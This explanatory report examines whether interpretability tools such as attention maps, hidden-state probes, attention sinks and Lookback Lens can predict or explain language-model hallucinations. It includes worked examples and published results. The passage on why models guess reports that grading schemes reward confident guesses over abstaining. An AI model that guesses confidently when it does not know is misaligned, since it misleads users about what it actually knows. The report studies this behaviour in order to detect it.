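# Can Interpretability Methods Tell When a Language Model Is About to Hallucinate?

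## What a hallucination is and what it would mean to see one coming

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, continues a text piece by piece. Its output is nearly always fluent, whether or not it is true. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or when the source text it is based on does not support it. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread from there to summaries and then to any fluent output that makes false claims about the world. Even the strongest models still hallucinate. On *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark of artificial environments, they make almost no mistakes about information directly in view, but they do make errors about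 earlier observations and about what will happen next.

Two kinds of hallucination need separate names because a detector that catches one can miss the other. A contextual hallucination contradicts or goes beyond the text in the model's prompt. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model summarizes a news article in which TechCorp's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations. A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world that comes from what training left in the model's parameters. Their example is a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

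A true statement can still be a contextual hallucination. Suppose the prompt contains a passage that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) counts this answer as a hallucination, although 1998 is right. Researchers disagree about other cases. If a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address, Liu and colleagues expect a summarization researcher to object to the answer and a researcher on general question answering to accept it. Many papers call contextual hallucinations "intrinsic" and factual ones "extrinsic", but in older work on summaries an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. These differences affect detectors because detectors learn from labelled answers, and changing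 the definition changes the labels.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text, even though a sentence beginning "X was born on..." needs a date. They make this precise by comparing generation with an easier task, sorting valid statements from errors. They prove that a model's rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice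 its error rate at the sorting task, provided its probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. They also derive a simpler bound for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

Later training reduces such errors, but the usual way of grading models works against it. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.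 OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

This account suggests that some hallucinations may have a warning sign. If the model didn't learn the date in training, its probabilities should be spread over many dates, and some trace of that spread may exist inside the network before it writes one. A popular myth is harder to detect, because training may support the wrong answer as strongly as it supports any right one.

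### How a transformer produces the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in detail. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A sampling rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The network drafts a whole answer and then checks it only if the draft and the check are both part of the text it generates.

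Inside the network, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, an open model common in this research, has 36 layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Many detectors read this hidden state because anything that influences the next word has to pass through it.

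A layer has two parts. A feed-forward block transforms each token's list separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it consists of many parallel units, the attention heads. For each token $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the hidden state, and for each token $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is

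$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each token $i$. The head then gathers

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

and a further matrix turns $o_i$ into an addition to token $i$'s hidden state. The table of all the $a_{ij}$ for one head over a text is its attention map, and this is what the familiar coloured displays show.

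Those displays leave out the value vectors. If three earlier tokens have scaled query-key products of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first looks dominant. But if their value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1, the weighted vectors have lengths of about 0.07, 0.49 and 0.09, and the second token contributes about seven times as much as the first. These numbers are invented, but Ferrando and colleagues raise the same general objection to relying on weights alone. The objection matters in practice because some tokens, often the first in the text, receive a lot of attention while carrying little meaning. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

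### The proposal, and three claims inside it

This report examines whether a model's internals could warn of a hallucination or explain it. Researchers might use a display of attention weights, a small classifier on the hidden states, or a model audit, which is a structured investigation of a model's behaviour and its causes. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from the Quebec research institute Mila, addresses only the warning. Mila's researchers fed models inputs degraded almost to noise, found that more and more internal "concept units" became active, and proposed monitoring those units to predict hallucinations. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) goes much further and argues that tracing the circuits behind false outputs lets interpretability both warn of errors and clarify why they occur.

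Evidence that a signal predicts hallucinations is often poor evidence that it explains them. A signal predicts hallucinations if it tends to be higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones. Even the length of an answer can do this, though it doesn't explain why the model hallucinates. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) sorted one model's answers about supplied documents by length in tokens. They found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth.

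Locating a hallucination means identifying where it occurs in the text. In the TechCorp summary, that means marking "exceeded" but not the correct revenue figure. Some authors instead use "locating" to mean identifying a place in the network, such as a particular head. Explaining a hallucination requires naming a cause, which can then be tested. If a certain head's failure to carry over the word "missing" produced the false summary, then repairing that head's output should repair the summary. Deliberately changing the internals in this way is called an intervention. Reading the internals, however accurately, cannot replace intervention, because a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this "causal gap" as a known limitation of classifiers trained on hidden states.

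"Seeing a hallucination coming" could also refer to several moments. The most demanding is position zero, when the model has processed the question but produced none of the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, call this the "to-be-generated" setting and compare it with a reading taken near the end of the finished answer. Detection can also happen during the answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token as it appears, so a made-up name or citation can be flagged while the model is still writing. Strictly, this detects the error as it occurs and does not predict it. An earlier study, *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023), reported that tokens preceding a hallucination could already predict it. A reading taken after the answer is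 not a forecast, though it may still stop the answer from reaching a user.

### Probes and how to score them

The small classifiers mentioned above are called probes. The simplest takes one hidden state $h$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training; the language model itself stays fixed. In Mrykhin and Malykh's main trivia experiment the procedure runs like this. The model answers 10,000 training questions. A program labels each answer as correct if it contains the reference answer and as hallucinated otherwise. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best separate the two piles. A further 1,000 questions serve to choose which layer to read, and 17,944 fresh ones test the result.

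The probe learns whatever distinguishes the groups of labelled answers, which may be something close to whether an answer is a guess, or may be the topic or phrasing of the question. Mistakes in the labels also affect what it learns. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues had another language model check names, dates and citations by web search. A human annotator agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 sampled cases. In a separate check with planted errors, the labelling system found about 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged items. Labels with these error rates are good enough for training, but they make any score computed against them somewhat less accurate.

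The usual score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a detector scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one:

| Score of the wrong answer | Correct answers it outranks | Pairs won |
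|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |

The detector ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.78 may be of limited use when errors are rare. In this example, an alarm set at 0.5 flags two of the three wrong answers and one of the three correct ones. At the same rates, if only ten of 1,000 answers were wrong, the alarm would flag about seven wrong answers and 330 correct ones, so only about one flag in fifty would be justified. The AUROC would still be 0.78, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked and not on how common errors are.

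An AUROC also needs a baseline for comparison. When Agnimo and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B, answer length alone reached an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty measures on the same answers. Among answers of similar length, the AUROC dropped to between 0.54 and 0.57. A good score on familiar questions also may not carry over to new ones. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two question sets and tested them on a third, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing.

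### Detectors that do not look inside

A probe has to beat cheaper or simpler methods to be worth the trouble. The cheapest uses the probability that the model gives its own words. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with $p_t$ the probability of the token chosen at step $t$, the average surprise is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t.$$

A high value means the model assigned little probability to what it wrote. But that probability depends on wording as well as content. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability between them, so each may look improbable even if the model always names the same city. Another method that takes little compute is to put the answer back into a prompt, ask the model whether it is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "True".

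Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by sampling. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generate ten answers to the same question and group those that imply each other, so that all the versions of "Paris" fall into one cluster. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in cluster $k$, the simplest form of the measure is

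$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which four answers confirm that a bank's profit rose and one denies it. The entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), about 0.50. If all five agreed, it would be zero. The clustering can be wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters, so a correct answer was wrongly flagged.

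Across 30 combinations of models and tasks in their tests, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy over word sequences and 0.687 for a hidden-state probe. Obeso and colleagues found the probe ahead on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, where a linear probe scored 0.87 and an adapted version of semantic entropy scored 0.71. But their probe was trained on token-by-token labels, and semantic entropy is hard to apply to a text with dozens of claims, so neither result settles whether a model's internal states or its outputs give the better signal. The probe does take less computation, since it needs one run of the model or less, while semantic entropy needs ten answers.

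Checking whether answers agree also misses some hallucinations. Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model that repeats the same misconception ten times gets an entropy of zero. Hajji and colleagues found that sampling methods worked on factual hallucinations but generally failed on contextual ones.

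Looking inside the model would add the most for these steady, repeated errors, but it can only help if the network processes a firmly recalled falsehood differently from a firmly recalled fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined hallucinations that arise through much the same recall process as correct answers. Detectors that read the internals of LLaMA models scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these hallucinations.

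## Do attention weights explain an output?

In the TechCorp example, a model was given a text in which revenue missed expectations, and it generated the claim that revenue exceeded them. Suppose an attention map shows that just before generating "exceeded", the model put most of its weight on "expectations" and almost none on "missed". Low attention to "missed" explains the error only if the weights reflect how much each token contributed, and if different weights would have produced a different word.

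*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it matches human intuitions about the text, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. The display in the example is plausible, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights are also faithful.

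### The tests of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained classifiers to judge film reviews, spot diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answer questions about news stories, among other tasks. Their main classifier was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer gave each word a weight, and the classifier made its prediction from the weighted sum of the words' vector representations.

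They compared these weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes when the input for that word changes slightly, and leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records the change in the prediction. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews from IMDb, $\tau$ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. If there are no ties, the two agreed on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs, where chance would give half. On posts about hockey and baseball, $\tau$ was only about 0.1. On all but one dataset, gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did.

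Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the classifier put a large weight on "waste", from "what a waste of time", and scored the review 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. They searched for the most different weights that would not change the prediction and found a set concentrated on "was", which also gave a score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either set of weights is misleading. But in records that the classifier labelled as diabetic, a few words nearly determine the label, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

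Their results also suggest that $\tau$ is lower when a model mixes information between neighbouring words. On the film reviews, it rose to about 0.65 in a simpler classifier that represents each word independently of its neighbours. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "was" may already contain information from "waste" before it reaches the attention layer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the items entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the words were processed before that. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. For comparison, they did the same with a random item. Across four datasets, in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the classification. When only one did, it was usually the removal of the top-weighted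 item.

Serrano and Smith also removed items, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision flipped. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. In ten of the 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, removing items in order of gradient instead took fewer removals for more than half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which is a weaker claim than saying it explains a decision.

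### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new set for each document separately, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and many different sets of 179 weights will yield the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation needn't be the only possible one, so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first set false.

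They ran four tests, again on BiLSTM classifiers. First they forced all the weights to be equal. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960 on one, 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). Attention can't explain much in a classifier that works almost as well without it, so they dropped both datasets. Next they retrained each model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights stayed much the same for sentences from film reviews. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably, which makes the altered weights there look less remarkable.

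Then they trained what Jain and Wallace had not: a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This worked. On IMDb the imitator reached an F1 of 0.906 with clearly different weights, and the original had 0.902. The remaining test fed various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, on the reasoning that good weights should point such a network to informative words. The F1 scores were:

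| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an imitator with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they are clearly not arbitrary. On the two sentiment tasks, the imitator's weights did worse than equal weights. But this test shows only that attention picks out informative words, not that the original model's prediction depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their successful imitators should concern anyone who wants attention to provide one true, faithful explanation.

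The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance, and both found that very different attention weights can yield the same predictions. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that some researchers later questioned why the faithfulness of attention matters when measures such as gradients already exist. One practical reason is that a model computes its attention weights anyway, while gradients need an extra pass through the network.

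### What carries over to language models

All of these experiments used small classifiers with one or two attention layers, and most had between two and ten possible answers. A current language model has dozens of layers with many heads each and picks from many thousands of tokens, so the correlations from 2019 may not hold for it. Serrano and Smith warned that their flip test would be too coarse for language modelling, where almost any change might alter the next word. But their basic method of changing the weights and checking whether the output changes still applies.

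Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. Earlier work had suggested that these tokens help a model hold on to context. Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to each such token's score, in every layer and head, before the scores were converted to weights. At the largest bonus, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, there were signs of harm in Llama-3.2-3B, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Yet inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve the models' predictions. The paper concludes that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, and that how much attention they receive matters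 little.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. The shift in attention was confirmed at a distance of five tokens, but the behavioural tests covered distances of 40 to 90 tokens, and the Llama results come from two random seeds. Raising the weights in every head at once could also hide an effect that depends on a few heads.

Attention weights averaged over heads can also fail to explain an output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbid a particular word. In cases where the model had a strong tendency to use the word anyway, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. So average attention to the instruction neither explained nor predicted these failures. The effect of removing a whole head can also differ from what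 its weights suggest. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes work from 2019 in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words had lower average attention but were essential for unusual inputs.

### Weight is only half of a contribution

Value vectors of unequal length account for some of these mismatches. Suppose a head gives the first of two tokens a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2. Their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The contributions then have lengths of

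$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 5 = 1.$$

A display would show the first token as four times as important as the second, although it contributes less than a tenth as much.

The first token contributes almost nothing itself, but its weight of 0.8 leaves only 0.2 for the second token. If the head could no longer attend to the first token, the second would receive the full weight of 1, and its contribution would grow from 1 to 5. Blocking attention to the first token would therefore show that it matters, but deleting its value vector would not.

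*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each token contributes to an attention head's output in BERT, an early transformer that analyses text but does not generate it. The measure is the length of the token's value vector, after the head's output matrix has transformed it, multiplied by the attention weight. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator, a special token that marks where a passage ends, but by this measure the separator contributes little. Its larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, so the two largely cancelled. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector before weighting was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words.

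The correction therefore matters most for special tokens and punctuation, though common words also tend to have shorter vectors. Multiplying the weights by vector length gives a better map, and in a German-to-English translation model it matched words between the two languages more accurately than weights alone. But it ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both appear important even though they cancel out.

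### Attention sinks

In today's language models, the most extreme mismatch is usually at the first token, which is often a special marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of all attention goes to this marker in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Attention sinks like this one form partly because the weights in a head have to add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and putting it on a token with a tiny value vector barely changes the head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads met this standard on ordinary text and 91% on random strings of tokens, so the meaning of the text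 can't be the main cause. The first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. When Gu and colleagues trained models with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B illustrates the arithmetic above. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

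Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads are useful in a deep network. If every head blended tokens in every layer, the hidden states would grow more alike until they became indistinguishable to the model. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, which they found in the Llama 3.1 family.

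Other work traces how the sink arises. In Llama-2-7B, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the weight on the first token jumps at around the second layer, just where that token's hidden state suddenly becomes much longer. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace the sink to a circuit of two blocks that needs no meaningful text, only the rule that tokens attend backwards. (Their "position zero" is the first token of the text, not the moment before an answer begins.)

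Some sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image transformers that look the same on an attention map. The first kind has value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length and lets a head do nothing. The second has value vectors of normal length and passes the same content to many tokens. Deleting the value vector of a sink of the first kind changed little, but removing attention to it disrupted the model, as expected from the arithmetic. Language models may also have both kinds. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that the sink encodes global information that shapes what the model writes.

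Attention sinks can distort measurements as well as visualizations. When Dangal and Shakya plotted attention against distance, it fell steadily and then jumped at exactly 100 tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was more than three times as high there as at a distance of five tokens. Their method of sampling positions had made the 100-token distance land on the first token, so they excluded the result.

### Tokens that have already mixed

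An attention map labels its columns with words, but after the first layer a head attends to hidden states that already contain information from other tokens. Heavy attention to the position of "expectations" could therefore bring in information about "missed".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights $A^{(\ell)}$, mixes in an equal share of "stay where you are", and multiplies the layers together:

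$$R = \bar A^{(L)} \cdots \bar A^{(2)} \bar A^{(1)}, \qquad \bar A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right).$$

The identity matrix $I$ is there because a layer adds to a token's hidden state and does not replace it. Take a text of three tokens, A, B and C, and a model with two layers. In the second layer, C gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to A, B and C, so B appears to matter eight times as much as A. But in the first layer B gave 0.8 of its own attention to A and 0.2 to itself, while C gave 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to the three tokens. After halving and adding the identity, C's second-layer row is 0.05, 0.4 and 0.55. The share of A in the final state of C is

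$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.1 = 0.265,$$

and the same sum for B gives 0.295. Most of B's apparent lead came from information it had picked up from A.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to measure its effect on the prediction. In the last of six layers, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model trained to classify sentiment, rollout was only slightly better, with a correlation with gradients of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

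They also warned that in models that write text, where tokens can only attend backwards, rollout would favour early tokens without a correction. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on such a model and found large artefacts, but on the last two patches of the input images rather than on the earliest tokens. On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method. The developers of this rival method ran the comparison and had to adapt rollout themselves, so the result may understate what rollout can do.

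Rollout may have a more basic problem in deep models. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses the mathematics of repeated averaging to show when the rows of a rollout table become nearly identical. Every token then appears to draw on the same sources in nearly the same proportions, so the table can't show why the model wrote one word and not another. The rows did converge with depth in the paper's trained models, but those models predicted age from blood measurements and other health data and did not process language. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, so the problem from the previous sections applies to it too. Hajji and colleagues still use rollout as one way to combine attention weights into a hallucination score, which is less demanding than explaining an output.

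### Work outside attention

Even corrected attention weights can't show what happens in the feed-forward blocks. Dangal and Shakya cite earlier research on GPT models that located factual associations mainly in these blocks. This is a particular problem for factual hallucinations. When a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, an attention map might show that it gathered information from "2023", "Nobel" and "Literature". The map might look the same if the model had correctly named Jon Fosse, because the wrong name may have come from a feed-forward block. Attention maps are better suited to contextual hallucinations, because the source text can reach the answer only through attention.

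### Poor explanations can still predict

A detector can use attention weights that aren't faithful, as long as they tend to differ between hallucinated and sound answers. They could differ for several reasons without causing the error. For instance, if a head usually attends to supporting text and the source contains none, its weight may go to a sink with a tiny value vector. That weight adds almost nothing to the prediction of the next word, but a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of missing support. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) does predict hallucinations from sink weights. Its detector relies most on sinks with large value vectors, so this mechanism can't fully explain the result, and the paper states that the result does not imply a direct cause.

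## Detectors that read attention maps

When a model summarizes an article, each head divides its attention between the article and the words the model has already written. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on this division because they suspected it would differ when a model makes something up. Later detectors summarize attention maps in other ways, but several of their papers still compare them with Lookback Lens.

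### Lookback Lens

Suppose the source has $N$ tokens and the model has written $t-1$ tokens so far. For one head, Chuang and colleagues take the average weight per token on each side,

$$A_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{t,i}, \qquad A_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_{t,j},$$

and combine them into the lookback ratio

$$\text{LR}_t = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{own}}}.$$

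If the source has 100 tokens, the answer so far has 20, and the head puts 0.6 of its attention on the source and 0.4 on the answer, the averages per token are 0.006 and 0.02. The ratio is then 0.006/0.026, or about 0.23. If the head puts 0.9 on the source and 0.1 on the answer, the ratio rises to about 0.64. (Some later papers put the answer's average in the numerator, so more attention to the source lowers the ratio.) The ratio also depends on the answer's length. With the original 0.6 and 0.4 split but 100 answer tokens, it would be 0.6, so it partly measures how much of the answer has been written.

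The model studied, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, has 1,024 attention heads, so there are 1,024 ratios for each token. The detector averages each head's ratios over a stretch of text and feeds the averages to a logistic regression, which estimates whether the stretch is free of hallucinations. For training data, the model wrote 1,000 summaries of news articles and answered 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the hallucinated parts and found none in about half of the summaries and two thirds of the answers. People also checked 70 of the summaries, and their judgements matched GPT-4o's 97% of the time.

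Chuang and colleagues tested the detector on the task that supplied its training data and on the other task. They compared it with a classifier that reads the hidden states of layer 28:

| Detector and training task | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
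| Hidden states, questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states, summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

All the numbers are AUROCs. In the columns for marked spans, the detector receives the annotated start and end of each hallucinated or non-hallucinated span. These annotations aren't available when a model is in use, so the columns for windows are more realistic. There the detector scores chunks of eight tokens, any of which may mix hallucinated and non-hallucinated words, and the lookback ratios reach only 0.66 on a new task. The hidden-state classifier does much better than the lookback ratios on the task it was trained on but worse on the other task, which suggests that it learned a good deal about the training task itself.

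The trained detector draws on two groups of attention heads, and both matter for its performance. In one group, more attention to the source is associated with text free of hallucinations, while in the other, more attention to the model's own words is. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the second group keeps the answer consistent with itself. The signal is also spread across many heads. When the detector is trained on question answering and tested on summarization, using only the ten most heavily weighted heads lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.71, while using 100 recovers most of the loss.

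Lookback Lens can also choose between drafts as a model writes. The model proposed eight continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scored them, and the model kept the one with the best score. On 1,000 articles from XSum, another news dataset, this reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414. A separate text-checking model gave almost the same improvement, but it was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, compared with 1,000 for Lookback Lens.

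### Diagonals, eigenvalues and trees

Other detectors measure the shape of the map instead of comparing source and answer. Two small maps with invented weights illustrate what they compute. Each has one prompt token followed by two answer tokens. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 in both maps. In map A, the answer tokens attend mostly to the prompt. Token 2 has a weight of 0.7 on token 1 and 0.3 on itself, and token 3 has 0.6 on token 1, 0.1 on token 2 and 0.3 on itself. In map B, each answer token attends mostly to itself. Token 2 has a weight of 0.2 on token 1 and 0.8 on itself, and token 3 has 0.1 on token 1, 0.2 on token 2 and 0.7 on itself.

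| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log of the diagonal | −0.80 | −0.19 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | −0.23, −0.10, 0 | −0.57, −0.30, 0 |
| Topological divergence | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Sink scores | 0.77, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.70 |

LLM-Check, a 2024 method, averages the logarithms of the weights on the attention map's diagonal, which are the weights each token gives to itself. It requires choosing a layer and a threshold, but no classifier training. Published accounts differ on whether higher or lower scores indicate hallucination. According to *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), hallucinations are associated with higher scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats a weak diagonal as the possible warning sign, and Binkowski and colleagues also describe lower values for hallucinated text.

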